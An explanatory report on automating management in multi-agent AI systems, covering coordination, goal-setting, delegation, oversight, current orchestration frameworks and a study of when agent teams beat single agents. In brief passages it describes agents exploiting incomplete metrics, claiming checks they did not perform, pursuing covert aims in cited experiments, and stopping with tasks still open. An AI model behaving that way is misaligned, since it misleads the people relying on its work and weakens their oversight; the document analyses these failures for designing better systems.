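# How far AI systems can automate coordination, goal-setting and evaluation in multi-agent work

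## Which parts of a manager's work are in question?

Automating management means using software to do what a manager does for a group of workers: divide a job, hand out the parts, follow up on them, and decide whether the result is good enough. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes that in ride-hailing and logistics, programs already assign people tasks, put the tasks in order and set the measures of performance. More recently, large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, reason and operate other software, have started both to do the work and to direct it, sometimes with people working under them.

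In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and Northeastern universities propose a field called Agent Management Science. Their reason is that the same set of AI workers often succeeds or fails at the same task depending only on how someone manages them. It is hard to say how much of a human manager's job AI systems can take over, mostly because "managing" covers several activities that have little in common except that the same person usually does them all.

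### One job, and who does what in it

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a client who wants an updated quarterly report. Somebody has to get the new figures, analyse them, write the text and tailor it to the client. The order matters, since nobody can write up figures that have not arrived. Somebody also has to assign each part, notice when one stalls, and approve or reject the finished report. In the paper's example, the tailoring task fails its check, and the manager halts the run to work out how to finish.

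The AI company Anthropic, quoted by the software developer Willison, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An LLM is a large language model, and the loop lets it act, see the result and act again. An agent working on the quarterly report might open the sales spreadsheet, find that March is missing, search the company's folders for it and carry on. Lattimer and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a "harness", the surrounding software that supplies tools, stored knowledge and other resources.

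A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or share files while they work on a task. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* notes that each agent has a separate context, which is the text available to the model at any moment. The agent that reconciled the sales figures may have found two of them doubtful, but the agent that writes the summary won't have that information unless it is passed on.

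The orchestrator is the agent or program that splits the task, hands out the parts and combines the results. A worker is an agent or a person who carries out one of those parts. An orchestrator that also follows progress, changes the plan and reports to the stakeholder is an AI manager. The stakeholder is the person or body who wants the work and whose preferences define success, in this case the client. Masters and colleagues expect an AI manager to turn a vague goal into a task graph (a list of tasks with arrows showing which must finish before which), assign the workers, monitor them, replan when something changes, and keep the stakeholder informed. They also model the arrangement formally as a game in which the players see only part of what is going on.

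### Coordination, goal-setting and evaluation

Nearly everything on that list is coordination: splitting, assigning, following up and replanning. *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994), a survey that drew on economics, computer science and organisation theory, gives the standard account. It defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities, so activities that don't depend on one another need no coordination. Each kind of dependency has its own remedies. Two workers may need the same scarce resource, such as the one accountant who can sign off figures, and a queue, a priority order, a budget, a manager's decision or a bidding scheme can settle who gets her first. Assigning tasks is a special case in which the scarce resource is a worker's time. One worker's output may be another's input, so the receiver has to be told when it is ready and get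 it in a usable form. Some activities must happen at the same time, or must not, as when two agents edit the same page. Several activities may be subtasks of one goal, so someone has to choose the goal and break it up.

Malone and Crowston distinguished goal selection from goal decomposition, and remarked that in computer systems "we usually think of the goals as being predetermined". Decomposition is part of coordination, while selection is part of goal-setting, which covers choosing the objective (the end that the whole work serves), fixing its limits, weighing competing aims, and revising any of these later. Goal-setting includes deciding, for example, whether a quarterly report should reassure the client or help the client decide whether to close a branch, and whether a report on Thursday with one estimated figure is better than an exact report on Monday. Running the task graph perfectly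 does not settle either question. Masters and colleagues leave control of the high-level objectives to the stakeholder, which creates two difficulties for their AI manager. It may be unable to observe directly how the stakeholder weighs cost, speed and quality, and the stakeholder can re-rank them halfway through the job.

Evaluation means accepting or rejecting work and, more rarely, asking whether the objective was worth pursuing. The first can easily be done without the second. Anthropic recommends a dedicated verification agent that receives the finished piece, clear success criteria and tools for testing, and that needs no explanation of why the piece looks as it does. Such an agent can confirm that every number in a report matches the ledger, but this check can't show whether the client needed those numbers, because the criteria came from elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues list two relevant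 properties of a task. Verifiability is how hard it is to check the outcome and how many resources checking takes, ranging from mathematical proofs, which are easy to check, to open-ended research. Subjectivity is the extent to which success is a matter of preference, as with a request for a compelling logo. For such tasks, they expect that a person will typically have to supply the values through rounds of feedback.

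In practice, a manager does several of these things at once. A manager who drops a section of the report to meet the deadline is replanning, and is also judging that punctuality matters more to this client than completeness.

### A ladder of goal-setting

Goals vary in scope. An agent that decides to open one file before another has set itself a very small goal, while a board that decides to stop publishing quarterly reports has made a large choice about what the firm is for. Saying only that AI systems can, or cannot, set goals doesn't distinguish between these cases. Five levels of scope are enough to separate them.

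| Rung | In the quarterly report | What the choice answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | Open the March sales file now | Does it advance the subgoal? |
| Subgoal (an intermediate aim) | Reconcile sales with the accounts before anyone writes | Does it bring the objective nearer? |
| Metric | Call the report accurate if every figure matches the ledger | Does a high score go with a report the client can use? |
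| Objective | Tell the client where the business stands, by Thursday, without disclosing salaries | Does the stakeholder want this? |
| Revision of the objective | Drop the update and write a warning about falling cash | Would the stakeholder want this, knowing the new facts? |

The right-hand column shows why a system might manage the lower levels and not the upper ones. The system can check a next step against a written subgoal, and a subgoal against the written objective, often within minutes. It can check the objective only against the stakeholder's preferences, which are partly unspoken and may change, and a bad choice may become apparent only months later, when the client has acted on the report. Better reasoning helps less with this choice than one might expect, because some of the missing facts are known only to other people.

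The metric is hard to classify because it looks technical but can replace the objective without anyone deciding that it should. Tomašev and colleagues describe the familiar AI version, in which designers give a system an incomplete objective and the system scores highly by exploiting the gaps. For example, if accuracy means that every figure matches the ledger, a report with only three figures can easily get a perfect score.

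Management researchers have written about revising objectives. Chris Argyris, who studied how organisations learn, compared ordinary problem-solving to a thermostat that turns on the heat whenever a room drops below 68 degrees. In a 1991 passage quoted by The Health Care Blog (2018), he then imagined a thermostat that could ask, "Why am I set at 68 degrees?", and consider other temperatures. He called the first kind single-loop learning and the second double-loop learning. *What is Double-Loop Learning?* describes the difference as changing the methods versus changing the objectives themselves. Even a thermostat that could question its setting would need a standard for judging temperatures, such as comfort or the fuel bill, and the household supplies it.

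Definitions collected in *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, differ on whether a system has to reach this top rung to count as autonomous. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 requires that a system be able to change its goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention. The US standards agency NIST, writing about unmanned vehicles and similar systems, and the German engineering academy acatech require only that a system reach goals set by others. An AI manager that ran the whole quarterly report unaided would meet acatech's definition. To meet ISO's, it would also have to be able to change the report's purpose or the field it worked in.

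The ladder orders choices by what they are judged against, so a higher choice is not always a harder one. Picking the next step in an unsolved research problem can be far harder than choosing the objective of a routine report, which a system could probably guess from last quarter's report. Most human managers also work below the top of the ladder. Malone and Crowston describe how a manager in a traditional hierarchy receives goals, breaks them into tasks and delegates the tasks. They also describe the reverse, where several people realise that what they are already doing could, with small additions, serve a new goal. A worker agent could start that process too. While checking sales, it might be the first to find the falling cash, which is evidence that the client needs a different report. Whether it may act on that evidence depends on its authority.

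### Delegation

Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting a task into pieces, so somebody has to answer for the outcome.

Economists study this as the principal-agent problem. The principal hands over work to an agent, called a delegate here to avoid confusion with AI agents. Under Jensen and Meckling's 1976 definition, quoted in Bocconi Fintech Lab's *Agency Theory*, the delegate also receives "some decision making authority". The problem arises from unequal information. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory to an orchestrator and its workers. Adverse selection (hidden information) means that before the work starts, the delegate knows something about itself that the principal cannot see, such as that it is bad at accounting. Moral hazard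 (hidden action) means that once the work is under way, the principal cannot see what the delegate does, such as whether it checked the figures or merely wrote that it had. Agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal intended and the one that results. Conflicting goals alone do not produce the problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that with equal information, a principal could in theory write a contract that makes even a delegate with other goals serve her.

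Rauba and colleagues give the example of an employer who cannot watch a gold miner at work. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one in three to two in three. Under a fixed wage the miner gains nothing by working hard, so the employer offers the lowest wage allowed, zero, and expects a profit of $1,000. A bonus of $100 for a good find makes hard work worthwhile, and the employer's expected profit rises to ⅔ × (2,000 − 100) + ⅓ × 500, or about $1,433.

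Only part of this carries over to AI workers. Unequal information does, because each agent has its own context. Pay does not carry over so simply. Lattimer and colleagues note that agents lack human incentives and motivations, though an operator can rewind, replay and copy them, which an employer cannot do with a miner. The literature is divided on conflicting goals. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models pursued covert aims, while Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, and put more weight on badly specified objectives. For a quarterly report, covert aims seem less likely than a worker misunderstanding its instructions in a way the orchestrator cannot see.

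Fama and Jensen's *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983) divides a decision into initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation, and monitoring (measuring performance and applying rewards). Fama and Jensen argue that where the people who run an organisation do not bear much of the gain or loss, the organisations that survive keep ratification and monitoring separate from initiation and implementation. A small firm whose owner does everything can do without this separation, because the owner bears the losses from mistakes. An AI manager bears none of the losses from its mistakes. If the report misleads the client, those losses fall on people. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, the same AI manager should not both plan the report and approve it, however skilled it is, although their reasoning leaves open whether the approver has to be human.

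*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds a rule that an agent in a longer chain of delegation may not pass on more authority than it received. If the client has not let the AI manager see the payroll, no worker under it may see the payroll either.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person approves each important decision, such as the task list, each draft and the final wording. With a human on the loop, a person sets the objectives, watches the work and can step in. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI accept both as forms of oversight, along with a third called human-in-command. Masters and colleagues want to move to the on-the-loop arrangement, where the AI manager runs the job from moment to moment, and they expect large gains in human productivity.

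Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, distinguishes working in the loop from working on it by what a person does about a bad result. In the loop, she corrects the faulty paragraph or tells the agent to. On the loop, she changes the harness that produced it, in particular its specifications, checks and guidance, so that next quarter's report comes out right too. Morris, a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, favours working on the loop because agents write code faster than people can inspect it, and a person who insists on reading every line becomes the bottleneck. He also separates a "why loop", in which people turn ideas into outcomes and revise the ideas, from a "how loop" that builds the product. People can stay outside the how loop entirely, stating what they want and leaving the rest to agents, but they still run the why loop, "because we're the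 ones who want what it produces". This argument concerns whose wants count, but much of the dispute over the upper rungs is about how well a system could predict those wants, which the argument does not address.

A person in either position may contribute very little. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes. It cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. Operators may also lack the authority to overrule a system, or feel unqualified to try. If a client approves forty task assignments without reading them, the AI manager has made all forty decisions, even though the client is formally in the loop.

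## How do current systems divide and assign work among agents?

In most current systems, a language model divides the work as it goes along. It reads the request, splits it into tasks and writes instructions for the agents that will do them, while ordinary software delivers the messages and enforces limits. Products differ considerably in how much of this they leave to the model and how much a developer or user decides beforehand.

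### One run, step by step

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has a Research feature that answers questions by running several search agents at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how these agents divide the work. A lead agent, the orchestrator, plans a strategy and saves it to a separate memory, because its context holds only 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the software cuts off anything beyond that. It then starts several subagents, each with its own context and its own part of the question. When their findings come back, the lead agent decides whether more research is needed. If so, it starts more subagents or changes the strategy. When no more is needed, a separate agent finds the source for each claim in the report.

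Web searches rarely have to wait for one another. Office tasks often do, so a general version of the loop needs a task graph:

```
read the request and write down the objective
write a plan: the tasks, and which must finish before which
save the plan outside the context
repeat
    for each task that is ready to start
        start a worker with a fresh context
        send it instructions
    collect the workers' outputs
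    check each output: accept it or send it back
    if an output upsets the plan, change the plan
until no task remains or the budget runs out
combine the outputs, check the whole, report to the stakeholder
```

For the quarterly report, the plan might contain five tasks: fetch the sales figures, fetch the accounts, reconcile them, write the text, and tailor it to the client. The first two don't depend on other tasks, so the orchestrator starts two workers at once. One returns the accounts. The other reports that March is missing from the sales spreadsheet, so the orchestrator adds a task to look for the March figures elsewhere and postpones the reconciliation. If the search fails, choosing between an estimate and a late report is a goal-setting decision that the loop doesn't settle, so the orchestrator has to ask the client or find the answer in the original request.

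Anthropic had a lot of trouble getting its lead agent to give workers good instructions. Early on, the lead agent might tell them little more than to research the semiconductor shortage. One worker then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic fixed this by having the lead agent give every worker an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The lead agent also judged poorly how much effort a question needed, and sometimes started 50 workers for a simple one. The engineers therefore wrote rules into its prompt that call for one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four agents for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research. A lead agent that follows such rules relies on its developers' judgment of how much effort each kind of question needs.

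A worker starts with little information beyond its instructions. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, part of the documentation for its Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents), lists what a new worker receives: a description of its role, the project's standing instructions, its tools, and one message from the orchestrator. It doesn't receive the orchestrator's conversation with the user. The orchestrator gets back only the worker's final message, so any doubts about the figures have to be in it. A newer option, the fork, gives the worker a copy of the whole conversation so far, but the orchestrator still gets back only the final message.

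Anthropic has changed how lead agents collect workers' reports since 2025. The lead agent in its Research system originally waited for a whole batch of workers to finish, so it couldn't redirect a worker that was working on the wrong thing, and one slow search could delay everything. In the current toolkit, workers run in the background by default, and the lead agent waits only when its next action needs a report.

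Agent teams can stop too early or run too long. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, which covers teams of its coding agent, warns that the lead agent may decide the team has finished while tasks are still open, and advises the user to tell it to keep going. Developers set caps to keep agents from running too long, for instance on the number of turns a worker may take.

### Who may message whom

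*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four coordination structures by the messages each allows. In the table, n is the number of workers, k is the largest number of steps any worker takes, r is the number of rounds in which the orchestrator hands out work, d is the number of debate rounds, and p is the number of rounds in which workers message one another.

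| Structure | Who exchanges messages | In the quarterly report | Calls to the model grow with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each worker sends its output to a combining step | Three agents each draft the report, and the drafts go end to end into one file | n × k |
| Centralized | The orchestrator and each worker | The orchestrator sends one worker for sales and one for accounts, and combines what they return | r × n × k |
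| Decentralized | Every worker and every other worker | Three agents draft, read one another's drafts and argue until they agree | d × n × k |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each worker, plus some pairs of workers | As in the centralized case, but the sales worker can ask the accounts worker about March | r × n × k, plus p |

With three workers taking ten steps each, the independent structure needs about 30 calls, plus one to combine the results. An orchestrator that sends the same workers out twice needs about 60, plus its own calls, and three rounds of debate need about 90. These figures are based on growth rates, so a real system's count will differ, but they show why extra rounds add more calls than extra messages do.

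The independent structure combines the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, because Kim and colleagues wanted to see what parallel work achieves without error correction. An orchestrator's policy determines how to merge the outputs, whether the orchestrator can overrule a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop. Kim and colleagues call this direction of activity "coordination" and the passing of messages "communication". In a debate among equals, the same messages serve both purposes.

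Most commercial products use a central orchestrator. Anthropic's Research feature is centralized, while Claude Code's agent teams are hybrid, since any teammate can message any other. The hierarchies also tend to be shallow. A Claude Code teammate can't start its own team. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex, its coding agent, lets the first agent start workers but by default stops those workers from starting more, because a broad instruction could otherwise cause repeated delegation and drive up costs.

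Some systems have taller hierarchies. Oskar Groth, the only person at the Mac software company Cindori, built one by hand and describes it in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026). Each area of the business, such as a product or customer support, has its own orchestrator. Another orchestrator above them does none of the areas' work, but routes new jobs, follows up on stalled ones and sends Groth a digest each morning. Below each area's orchestrator are agents he calls owners, each responsible for one outcome, such as a fixed bug. He defines an outcome as something worth prioritising and accepting by itself, which is close to how a manager would divide responsibility among staff.

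### Keeping a common record

The simplest way for agents to share what they know is to send messages. In an agent team, each agent has a mailbox, a file on the user's computer, and the software automatically delivers new messages and labels them as coming from another agent. The label matters because a teammate can't approve a permission request on the user's behalf, and an agent that has been refused permission can't get around the refusal by asking a teammate to act instead.

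Messages are a poor record of who is doing what, so most systems add a task list. In an agent team, each task is pending, in progress or completed, and nobody can claim it until the tasks it depends on are completed. The lead can assign tasks, or a teammate that has finished one can claim the next available task. A file lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task. The lock and the dependency rule handle the scarce resources and prerequisites that Malone and Crowston describe, as long as the list is accurate. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it until the user or the lead notices.

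Agents do their work in shared files, and two agents that edit the same file can overwrite each other's changes. Anthropic therefore advises giving each teammate a different set of files. Groth's owners each work in a separate copy of the code and merge it after review.

A progress ledger is a running record of the whole job, including what is open and what has stalled. Research's saved plan is a small example. Groth's orchestrators at first kept a pinned page of current priorities on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes. His current system keeps a company-wide list of open work. A ledger stored outside any agent's context survives when that context fills up or the agent stops, and a person can read it without opening a dozen conversations.

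### The main frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic offers several ways to divide work among agents, which its *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* distinguishes by what controls the plan. With subagents, Claude decides turn by turn what to start next. The developer can define roles beforehand, giving each a description, instructions, a set of tools and a model. A reviewer, for example, might be allowed to read files but not change them. Claude then reads the descriptions to match tasks to roles.

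Agent teams, which are still experimental, also leave the plan with a lead agent, but the workers last longer and can argue with one another. Anthropic suggests three to five teammates with five or six tasks each. A teammate can be required to write a plan and request approval before it changes anything, but the software approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reading it. The teammate's individual edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks.

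In a dynamic workflow, Claude writes its plan for the job as a script, and the software runs it with up to 16 agents at a time by default and 1,000 in all. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) dates the release of dynamic workflows to the last week of May 2026. For a company with 200 branches, a script could start one agent per branch to check its sales, have a second agent try to refute each suspected error, and pass any errors that weren't refuted to another agent that writes the summary. The results stay in the script, so they don't fill Claude's context.

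Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* says that the plan stays on track however large the task gets. Using a script does prevent steps from being forgotten, but the script can't respond to a discovery its author didn't plan for, and the user can't give new instructions until the run ends. If one agent finds that the branch it was assigned to check has closed, the remaining agents carry on regardless. The user may review and approve the planned phases before the run, but in some settings the software asks for approval only once or never.

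OpenAI's Codex organises its work in threads, which the company's *Codex App Server* defines as conversations between a user and the agent. Each thread is made up of turns, and each turn is one request and the work that follows. HexDocs, a documentation site for programmers, lists tools that let an orchestrating agent start another agent, send it input, resume it, wait for it and close it. According to OpenAI's documentation of May 2026, Codex starts worker agents only when the user explicitly asks, runs at most six at once by default, and waits for all the requested results before it answers. For repetitive jobs, it can read a spreadsheet and start one worker per row.

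Over the summer of 2026, the Codex app began letting one thread start other threads and send them messages. Groth noticed that an agent could now take over his work of copying bug reports between conversations and remembering which agent was working on which part of the code. He gave each project an orchestrator that builds nothing itself and is his only point of contact. After about a month he moved the same setup to Claude and found that he had to step into individual threads less often. He credits the model for the improvement, though this is one user's impression. The code editor company Cursor sells a similar system, in which a coordinator that writes no code directs up to thousands of agents and, according to its changelog, brings the finished work back to the user to check.

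In LangGraph, an open-source framework from LangChain, a developer can define the plan in advance as a graph. Each node is an agent or an ordinary function, the arrows determine what runs next, and all nodes read and write a shared state. Microsoft's Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit, both introduced in 2025, support both fixed sequences like these and orchestrators that choose the next step themselves. A fixed graph suits a report that follows the same steps every quarter, but it is less useful when nobody knows the steps until the work has begun.

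The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, gives agents a standard way to reach tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in 2025, lets agents from different developers hand tasks to one another. An agent publishes a card describing its abilities, and another agent can send it a task and follow its status. Neither protocol ensures that these descriptions are accurate or clear. Anthropic found that tool descriptions varied widely in quality and that a bad one could lead an agent to take a completely wrong approach. An orchestrator that chooses among unfamiliar agents by their cards has the same problem, which principal-agent theory calls hidden information.

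### The dispute of June 2025

Anthropic published its account of Research one day after *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), a prominent warning against building multi-agent systems like it. Walden Yan is a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. He imagines an orchestrator that splits up the work of cloning the game Flappy Bird, assigning the background to one worker and the bird to another. The first misreads its task and produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird that moves wrongly, and the last agent has to combine the two flawed pieces. Giving both workers the full history of the job would help with the misreading, but they could still choose clashing visual styles because neither can see what the other is doing.

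Yan drew two principles from this. The first is that agents should share their complete histories, because a single message leaves out too much. The second is that every action involves unstated decisions, which will conflict if several agents act at once. The simplest design that follows both principles is one agent working through the job in order, with a second model to compress the history when it gets too long.

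Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than the titles suggest. Anthropic reported that its team of agents beat a single agent on its internal research tests, but it also called most coding a poor fit because fewer parts of the work can run in parallel. Cognition's Yan noted that the subagents in Claude Code at that time usually just answered questions and never worked in parallel with the main agent. The cases differ in whether one agent's choices constrain the others. Agents can read separate web pages without affecting each other, but an agent that writes half of a program constrains how the other half can be written. Cognition had not changed its view by that September, when Yan defended single agents for coding in a session recorded in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025).

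By the following April, Cognition was running multi-agent systems itself. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that they work when several agents contribute ideas and only one writes. In one arrangement, a second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58 percent of them severe. The reviewer does best when it shares no context with the coder beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with Yan's first principle. He offers two explanations. The reviewer has to reason backwards from the code, so it questions things the coder took for granted, including mistakes in the user's instructions. Models also make worse decisions as their context grows, so an agent that hasn't spent hours on the job has an advantage. The coder then uses its fuller knowledge of the user's wishes to decide which of the reviewer's complaints to act on.

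Cognition also has a manager Devin that splits larger jobs among child Devins. This arrangement is slightly at odds with the single-writer rule, since each child works on its own piece, and Yan says making the whole feel coherent took more effort than Cognition expected. Yan still calls free-form swarms, in which agents negotiate in arbitrary networks, mostly a distraction.

Anthropic has gone further into parallel writing. It recommends agent teams for new modules, with each teammate owning a separate piece, and dynamic workflows for converting hundreds of files, each in its own isolated copy. It still prefers a single session or subagents for sequential tasks, edits to the same file, and work with many dependencies. Separate files prevent overwriting, but they don't prevent the conflicting decisions described in Yan's second principle. If one worker writes the sales section of the quarterly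 report and counts returned goods as negative sales, while another writes the costs section and counts them as an expense, the report is wrong even though neither has overwritten the other's work. Parallel writing is safest when someone has settled such questions in advance, as in a mechanical conversion from one programming language to another. Yan's 2025 argument has held up well on this point, although the practical advice in his title has not.

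### Training an orchestrator

Part of the difficulty is that developers have given models little practice in delegating. Yan (2026) finds that manager agents trained on small jobs give overly detailed instructions, which backfires when the manager isn't familiar with the code. They also assume that their workers have the same information they do. Workers don't report discoveries that should change other agents' work, because nothing in their training required it. Most of the systems above depend on prompts, which can reduce these faults. The alternative is to train the orchestrator to delegate through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a job many times, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and training makes the choices behind the better scores more likely.

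Kimi K2.5, a model released by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in January 2026, has an agent swarm led by an orchestrator. The orchestrator creates the workers' roles as it goes, without a developer or user defining them, and can start up to 100 workers. Moonshot trained the orchestrator but kept the workers' model fixed. If both had learned at once, Moonshot couldn't have told from the score alone whether a good result came from a better plan or better workers.

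Without an added incentive, an orchestrator in training tends to settle into doing everything one step at a time. Splitting a job badly scores worse than not splitting it, so the orchestrator never gets enough practice to learn to split well. Moonshot therefore rewarded it for starting workers in parallel early in training, then phased the reward out because a permanent one would have taught it to start workers needlessly. Moonshot also measured time along the longest chain of steps, so adding workers counted as saving time only if it shortened that chain.

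Such training moves the choice of plan and roles from people to the model, but the developer still has to write the scoring rule. Questions with known answers are the easiest to score, and an orchestrator trained on them may learn to divide work well without learning what a particular client wants. Cognition found a related limit in one of its smaller models, which could consult a stronger model but was bad at choosing when to do so. Yan regards that as a training problem too, and plans to train later models on such exchanges.

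### Who decides what

The table separates the developer, who builds the system or supplies its software, from the user, who runs it on a particular job. In the systems where the orchestrator makes the plan, the objective still comes from the user. Codex comes nearest to an exception. A user can give it a lasting goal with a measurable target, and OpenAI suggests that users who find the goal hard to define have Codex interview them and draft one. The user can still edit, pause or clear the goal. Who applies the acceptance test varies more. In several systems, the orchestrator that made the plan also decides whether the outcome is good enough, unless the user adds a check. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, planning the work and judging its outcome should be separate roles.

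| System | Objective | Plan | Roles | Stopping rule | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed graph, as in LangGraph | Developer, with the user's request | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Claude Research (2025) | User | Orchestrator | Orchestrator, within types the developer set | Orchestrator | Orchestrator, then user |
| Subagents in Anthropic's Agent SDK | User or developer | Orchestrator | Developer, with a general-purpose worker as fallback | Orchestrator, under the developer's turn limits | Orchestrator |
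| Claude Code agent teams | User | Orchestrator; user can redirect | Orchestrator or user | Orchestrator; user can overrule | Orchestrator, plus any automatic checks the user adds |
| Claude Code dynamic workflows | User | Orchestrator, in a script the user can read first | Orchestrator | Orchestrator's script, under the developer's cap | Checks in the script, then user |
| Codex subagents | User | User asks for the split; orchestrator runs it | User's role files or the developer's built-in roles | Orchestrator, once all results are in | User |
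| Kimi agent swarm | User | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Orchestrator, then user |

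## When does a team of agents do better than one agent?

When agents split a job, they use time and text to give instructions, report back and combine results. A lone agent could spend that time and text on the job itself. A team is worth having only if it gains more than this overhead from working in parallel, searching more widely or catching its own mistakes. Kim and colleagues, who distinguished the four coordination structures, set out to measure both the overhead and the gains under controlled conditions. They published their study in December 2025 and have since revised it.

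### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues ran a single agent and the four kinds of team on six benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. They used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested all 45 combinations of model and arrangement on four of the benchmarks, but only 40 on the other two because Anthropic had withdrawn one of its models by then, for a total of 260.

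Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. The members of a team shared that budget, while a single agent could use all of it for extra rounds of its own. Without this control, a team of three might do better simply because it did three times as much reasoning.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent succeeds | Best team | Lowest result reported for a team |
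|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Tasks for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts spread over many web pages | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralized, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
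| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

The figures in brackets are changes relative to the single agent, so the 80.8% gain on financial analysis is an increase of 28 percentage points. The average change across all benchmarks and team structures was −0.3%, and teams therefore did about as well as the single agent overall.

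The records of individual runs explain the two extremes. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent did anything useful, because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between the agents used up budget needed for crafting. In the financial tasks, a single agent searched the news, then the company's filings, then other sources, and ran out of steps before it had examined any of them in depth. A team could assign news and regulation to one agent, the filings to another and the company's operations to a third, and the orchestrator then combined their findings.

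The financial and Minecraft tasks differed in whether the work could be divided into parts that agents could do separately. Difficulty doesn't account for the contrast, because Kim and colleagues gave the financial tasks 0.41 and the Minecraft tasks 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines difficulty with how far each step depends on the last. The quarterly report includes both kinds of work. Two agents can fetch the sales figures and the accounts at the same time, but reconciling them is closer to crafting the wall, since each correction changes what remains to be explained.

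### What the overhead formula counts

Coordination overhead is the extra work a team does compared with one agent on the same task:

O = (T_multi − T_single) / T_single × 100%

Kim and colleagues describe this overhead in some places as messages and in others as tokens, but the percentages they report match only the number of turns, where a turn is one exchange in which a model reasons and responds. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralized team took 27.7, so

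O = (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 × 100% ≈ 285%

An overhead of 285% therefore means almost four times as many turns. Independent teams had an overhead of 58%, decentralized teams 263% and hybrid teams 515%.

Because the token budget was fixed, more turns meant shorter ones. Dividing 4,800 tokens by 7.2 turns gives about 670 tokens a turn for the single agent, while the centralized team had about 170, or perhaps 130 words in which to read a colleague's message, think and act. This squeeze is the main cost of teamwork in the experiment. (One reported figure doesn't fit it. Centralized teams had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as single agents, at nearly the same success rate, which could not happen if both had used the same number of tokens. The turn counts are a safer basis for comparison.)

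The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, and they conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too little budget left to reason well. That limit assumes a fixed budget, and even then it doesn't always hold, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents in their tests with up to nine.

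They also argue that the squeeze is worst on tasks with many tools, because choosing a tool and filling in its settings takes up much of a turn. The evidence is weak. Decentralized teams came out slightly ahead on Workbench, which offers 16 tools, the most of any benchmark, and centralized teams did badly on Terminal-Bench, which offers only two. In the fitted equation, the term that combines efficiency with the number of tools has a negative sign. Read literally, that means an efficient arrangement helps less when there are many tools, the opposite of what we would expect if the squeeze were worst on those tasks.

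### The 45 percent rule

The study's best-known result is a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. The reasoning is that an agent that usually succeeds leaves few failures for other agents to correct, but coordinating those agents still takes as much work.

The number comes from a regression, an equation fitted to all 260 results. In that equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236 × P, where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect falls to zero when P reaches 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to an ordinary success rate of roughly 45%.

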